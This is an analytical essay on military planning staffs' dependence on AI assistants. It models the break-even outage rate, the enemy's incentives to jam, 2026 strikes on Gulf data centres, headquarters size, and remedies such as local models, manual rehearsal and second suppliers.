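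The failed night attacks also show that an AI outage has to last long enough for the staff to notice it, decide what to do and finish something by hand. If it lasted only half an hour, officers could wait for the assistant to return, and the test would mostly measure their patience. For a brigade with 16 hours to plan, the outage should probably last at least until the order is due.

The main obstacle is that exercises have other purposes. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, sends teams to attack the networks of American headquarters during exercises. Its *Cyber Assessment Program*, which covers 2021, reports that the people in charge seldom allowed realistic effects because these might spoil the rest of the training. It warns that this gives staffs and their leaders a "false sense of confidence". DOT&E proposed making fighting through a cyberattack a stated objective of every major exercise,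 so that an outage would count as part of the training.

Two years later, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* described a less disruptive method, in which specialists worked out what a successful cyberattack would have done to the mission and the exercise's controllers wrote those effects into the scenario. The office also designed wargames for conditions that commanders generally wouldn't allow in an exercise. Both methods let a headquarters practise for an attack without losing its real network for a day.

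Withdrawing an AI assistant should be easier to arrange than jamming GPS. Jamming can affect civilian aircraft, and Waters notes that aviation officials sometimes call to stop it in the middle of training. Suspending a staff's accounts affects nobody outside the exercise. A staff college could reserve one planning problem in each course for a test without the AI and grade it separately, so that the outage wouldn't ruin the other exercises.

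## When is the gain worth the dependence?

Once an army has measured its staffs' unaided (U), aided (A) and denied (D) scores, it can calculate how often they could lose the AI before they would have been better off never using it.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the AI is absent for a share *p* of planning tasks. A staff that has adopted it scores D on those tasks and A on the rest, so its average score is

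(1 − *p*)A + *p*D

Adopting the AI pays when this average is higher than U, which is the case when

*p* < (A − U) / (A − D)

The numerator is the gain, and the denominator is the gain plus the dependence cost. With the scores from the four-group example (U = 60, A = 72 and D = 48), the threshold is 12/24, or 0.5. The army benefits overall if its staffs have the AI for more than half of their planning tasks.

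This treats all tasks as equally important. If decisions made without the AI matter three times as much as the others, each loss of 12 points counts as 36. Adoption is then worthwhile only when 12(1 − *p*) is greater than 36*p*, so the threshold falls to 0.25.

Monthly rehearsal without the AI, which raises D to 57 in the same example, changes both figures:

| | Denied score | Threshold, all tasks equal | Threshold, denied tasks count three times |
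|---|---|---|---|
| **No rehearsal** | 48 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| **One day a month** | 57 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

One eight-hour day of rehearsal a month takes 96 hours a year from each officer, about 5% of their working time, or 960 hours from a staff of ten. If losing that time for other training lowered the aided score by one point, rehearsal would still be worthwhile if the AI were unavailable for more than 10% of tasks, or more than about 4% if those tasks counted three times as much as the others.

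The rule favors adoption because it compares AI-trained staffs only with staffs that never use AI. An army could also train its staffs by hand and give them the assistant in a crisis. In the example, such staffs score 66 with the AI and 60 without it, so they do at least as well as U whether or not the AI is available. Training with the AI beats this policy only if the AI is unavailable for less than a third of tasks, or less than two thirds if staffs rehearse monthly. But an army may struggle to withhold a useful tool until a crisis.

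### What if the enemy chooses when the AI fails?

The rule treats *p* as fixed, but an enemy can raise it and has more reason to do so when staffs are more dependent. In the example, the AI-trained staff loses 24 points when the AI is cut off, or 15 if it rehearses, while a hand-trained staff loses only six.

Jamming gives away the jammer's position, so suppose the enemy jams a headquarters only if this lowers the plan's score by at least 18 points. It would then jam as often as it could against the staff that never rehearses. If it succeeded on 60% of tasks, that staff would average 57.6, which is worse than if it had never had AI. The enemy would leave the rehearsed staff alone, so that staff might lose its AI on only 10% of tasks, through ordinary faults, and average 70.5. Rehearsal could thus reduce *p*, the share of tasks on which the staff loses its AI, as well as raise D. However,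 the enemy would have to know that the staff rehearses, and might jam it anyway to cut its radios.

An enemy would also save its effort for the decisions that matter most. If it can deny the staff AI advice on only one plan in ten, the staff still gains 12 points on each of the other nine. But those gains don't outweigh the loss on the tenth if that plan matters more than the other nine combined, as a plan to save an encircled division might.

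Schneider (2016), in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, describes the general problem as a capability/vulnerability paradox, in which the networks that make a force more effective also make it more vulnerable to attack. She calls a force digitally enabled if it can fall back on older methods and digitally dependent if it can't. One example is the upgraded SA-3 air defence missile. Its advertised chance of destroying a target rises from 0.5 with the old analogue radar to between 0.72 and 0.99 with a digital one, but crews trained on the digital radar may lose the ability to notice and override deception. Those figures correspond to U and A, but Schneider gives none for D, which an army would need to know before buying the upgrade.

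She also argues that dependence makes war more likely. In a crisis, the weaker side has a reason to attack the stronger side's networks first, and the stronger side has a reason to strike before that happens. She supports this with reasoning and historical analogy, such as Japan's dependence on imported oil before Pearl Harbor, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate. In a later article, *The capability/vulnerability paradox and military revolutions*, Schneider attributes the danger to dependence combined with an enemy's ability to exploit it. Better-protected networks should therefore help even if staffs remain dependent.

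The war with Iran shows that an enemy will attack the data centres that AI runs on, but it does not show that such attacks can cut a planning staff off from its AI assistant. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Amazon hosts Maven, and it also hosts Claude, which US forces reportedly used for intelligence assessments and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran (Fortune's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that this military use made the Gulf's data centres targets.

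But RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether those buildings were used for any military work. They may not have been, because US rules cited in Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* keep military data in the United States or on American bases unless officials specially authorise moving it.

By August Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf, according to Egypt Independent. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that in September Amazon announced it couldn't recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. An army's estimate of *p* would have been badly wrong if it had been based on Amazon's peacetime reliability.

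### What do average scores leave out?

An average can hide rare disasters. An average score of 48 without the AI could mean that every plan scores 48, or that four in five score 55 and the fifth scores 20. Suppose that 4% of plans by hand-trained staffs fail disastrously, compared with 2% by AI-trained staffs with the AI and 20% by AI-trained staffs without it. Adoption would then cause more disasters than it prevented if the AI were unavailable for more than 11% of tasks, even though average scores would favor adoption until it was unavailable for 50%.

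To distinguish 20% from 4%, a trial needs 60 or 70 plans in each group, about as many as it needs to detect a medium gain. To distinguish 4% from 2%, it needs more than 1,000 in each group. An army can therefore learn fairly easily whether an outage would be dangerous, but will struggle to show that a working assistant prevents disasters.

The scores also change over time. If skill fades, or new officers never acquire it, D will keep falling after adoption. Suppose D is 57 in the first year and drops three points a year as officers who learned to plan by hand leave. The threshold would be 0.8 in the first year, 0.5 in the fourth and 0.33 in the eighth. An army that lost its AI on 40% of tasks would benefit for five years, break even in the sixth and do worse after that. By then it would have few people left to teach planning by hand, so it couldn't quickly return to U.

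Better AI may not solve this problem. If A rose to 84 while D fell to 36, the threshold would still be 0.5, because the gain and the loss from dependence would both have doubled. But a staff would lose 48 points in an outage instead of 24, so the enemy would have twice as much reason to cause one.

The case for adopting AI also depends on the opponent. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, warn that without AI-enabled staffs American commanders will lose the race with China to decide faster. A plan that scores 60 against a slow opponent may well score less against one that can replan in an hour. Suppose that an opponent with AI lowers U to 54 and A to 70, so that the gain rises by a third, from 12 points to 16. If D falls to 42, the dependence cost stays at 12 and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.57, which strengthens the case for adoption. If D falls to 36, because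 a staff that has just lost its AI suffers most against a faster enemy, the dependence cost rises by half, to 18, and the threshold drops to 0.47. Competition makes staying at U worse, but it justifies more dependence only if the gain grows by a larger proportion than the dependence cost. Jensen and Strohmeyer also note that Chinese doctrine aims to disrupt American decision networks, which suggests that *p* would be high in the war they have in mind.

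### Should headquarters be smaller?

An army may be tempted to cut staff posts if software does much of the reading and drafting. In American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), Jensen argues that headquarters have grown so large to handle more information that extra people add little and coordination is very difficult. Ten officers form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, while six form 15.

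Small headquarters may also survive longer. Richards and Arrington point out that smaller headquarters are easier to disperse and have a smaller physical and electronic signature. Military Strategy Magazine calls dispersing command posts a tactical necessity for the Army.

The published comparison of smaller staffs is weak evidence that they plan better. Jensen and Strohmeyer describe three designs, which they developed and challenged in three workshops with experienced officers. They prefer the "Adaptive Staff", in which a few officers direct a planning agent while other agents check its output against supplies, readiness and the enemy's likely routes. This design scored best against a Chinese blockade, a campaign of strikes and a landing. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did the scoring, so the ranking is only a prediction by language models of how staffs that use language models would perform.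 The Pentagon's AI office funded the work, according to Jensen and Strohmeyer's summary, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells such agents.

The case for keeping more people is that they provide a reserve. Richards and Arrington warn that a small staff may not cope with losing a section chief during a crisis, or with a severed network link. They would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keep the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. For example, software could maintain the running estimates that now take up a lot of officers' time.

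*From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College publication, notes that AI command systems may leave people with less of a role in assembling the picture of the battlefield and more in interpreting it. This division is sensible while the AI works, but in an outage somebody has to produce the information by hand, and the army would have cut the posts that did that work. Officers who have only interpreted the picture may struggle to assemble it themselves.

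Whether a smaller staff is worth this risk depends largely on how much safer it is. Suppose a staff of ten and a staff of six both score 72 with AI, but without it the ten score 48 and the six score 40. A destroyed headquarters scores zero. If the larger headquarters survives 85% of the time and the smaller one 95%, the smaller one has the higher average score unless the AI is unavailable for more than 72% of tasks. If the smaller one survives only 87% of the time, that threshold falls to 19%. An army could estimate survival rates from exercises by recording how often the opposing force finds and hits each kind of headquarters.

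Losing the network does more harm to a dispersed staff. Officers in one tent can still plan by hand around a map, but officers at three sites need a link just to talk to each other, so the same jamming could cut them off from both the AI assistant and their colleagues. An army could keep all ten posts instead of cutting some, put six officers at the main site and have the other four practise planning by hand at a second one. Those four would be a trained reserve that could start work without the network.

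Richards and Arrington propose that the Pentagon choose one headquarters as a testbed for different AI-enabled staff designs. A pilot would be good for finding practical problems, such as a section with no one to run it while its chief sleeps. But it couldn't show which design produces the best plans, because one headquarters with one commander is a single case. Jensen and Strohmeyer propose several years of wargames that test competing designs on the same scenarios, with annual reports to Congress. This would provide a better comparison. In either case, the army should test the designs with the AI switched off before it cuts any posts, since experienced planners take years to replace.

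### Which ways of reducing the cost work best?

An army can reduce the harm from dependence by making outages rarer or by helping staffs cope with them. The best choice depends on what causes the outages. Suppose a staff loses its AI on 30% of tasks: 15% because the enemy jams the link, 5% because the supplier's service fails, and 10% because the headquarters has no power or working computers. A smaller model on a local computer, which scores 66, would still work during jamming and supplier failures, while a second supplier would help only with supplier failures.

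| | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Never had AI** | 60.0 |
| **AI with no precautions** | 64.8 |
| **AI and a second supplier** | 66.0 |
| **AI and monthly rehearsal** | 67.5 |
| **AI and a local model** | 68.4 |
| **AI, a local model and rehearsal** | 69.3 |

The local model is better than rehearsal here because jamming is the main cause of outages. If every outage were a power failure, the local model would add nothing, but rehearsal would help as much as it does now.

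#### Local models

Jensen and Strohmeyer want the Pentagon to pay for computers that can run AI agents close to the fighting, and for an independent study of how many it would need. The technical case is sound, but no one has published a trial of a staff switching to a local model under jamming. Corbett's West Point prototype ran on one desktop computer but handled only about ten soldiers a side.

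A local model also needs local copies of orders, maps and manuals. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite a test called HalluLens in which leading models made up answers to 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but a staff shouldn't rely on any model's memory for the weight limit of a bridge. If a local model covers most outages, officers will rarely plan by hand, so D could fall further unless they also practise doing so.

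#### Rehearsal without AI

Rehearsal helps with every kind of outage, including unforeseen ones. Most of the evidence that it works comes from jamming exercises without comparison groups, in which brigades practised keeping their communications going. No study has measured how much a day of manual planning each month preserves, so the rise from 48 to 57 is an assumption. Rehearsal is probably the easiest of the four remedies to test, because an army can assign it at random and needs no new equipment.

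#### Human-first drafting

Samuel Canter, a civilian planner at the Pentagon, recommends in War on the Rocks that staff officers work out the who, what, when, where and why of a problem before they open an AI tool. They can then use the AI to break the problem down or to argue against their plan. He is mainly concerned that a staff that automates its analysis can't explain how it reached its conclusions.

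Canter offers this as professional advice and doesn't test it. Experiments suggest that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance, so the habit would also help while the AI is working. Nobody has tested whether it preserves planning skills over months, and a staff in a hurry is likely to skip it.

#### A second supplier

The Pentagon has had to change suppliers at short notice. In February 2026 the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic, whose models were the first on the Pentagon's classified networks, after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An appeals court upheld the decision in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

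The military kept using Anthropic's models after the ban. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven on the first day of the war with Iran. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that by April generals and regional commands were calling small AI companies. In May the Pentagon raised the number of suppliers approved for its most secret networks from one to eight. Even so, Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected moving classified work off Anthropic's models to take until October, about eight months after the ban.

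Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote late that month in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. Their evidence that the military was struggling to remove Claude includes press reports from March, so the problem may have eased since. The case shows that replacing a supplier can take most of a year, but not how much planning suffered, because nobody has published staffs' scores from before, during or after the change.

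A second supplier that is already approved and connected would shorten the gap, but only when the two don't fail together. Suppose the satellite link is down for 5% of tasks and each supplier's service independently fails on 5%. With one supplier, a staff has no AI for about 10% of tasks. With two, it still has none for about 5%, nearly all because of the link. Two suppliers in the same data centre would also both fail if the centre went down. After the strikes in the Gulf, most of Amazon's customers resumed work in other regions from backups or copies of their data, so where a staff keeps its files may matter as much as whose model it uses.

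Adding suppliers also means more testing. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon has gone from one supplier to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate models. Officers who know one model's typical mistakes would have to learn another's in the middle of a crisis if they had to switch models. Planning one exercise in four with the backup model would give them some practice, but leave less time with the model they normally use.
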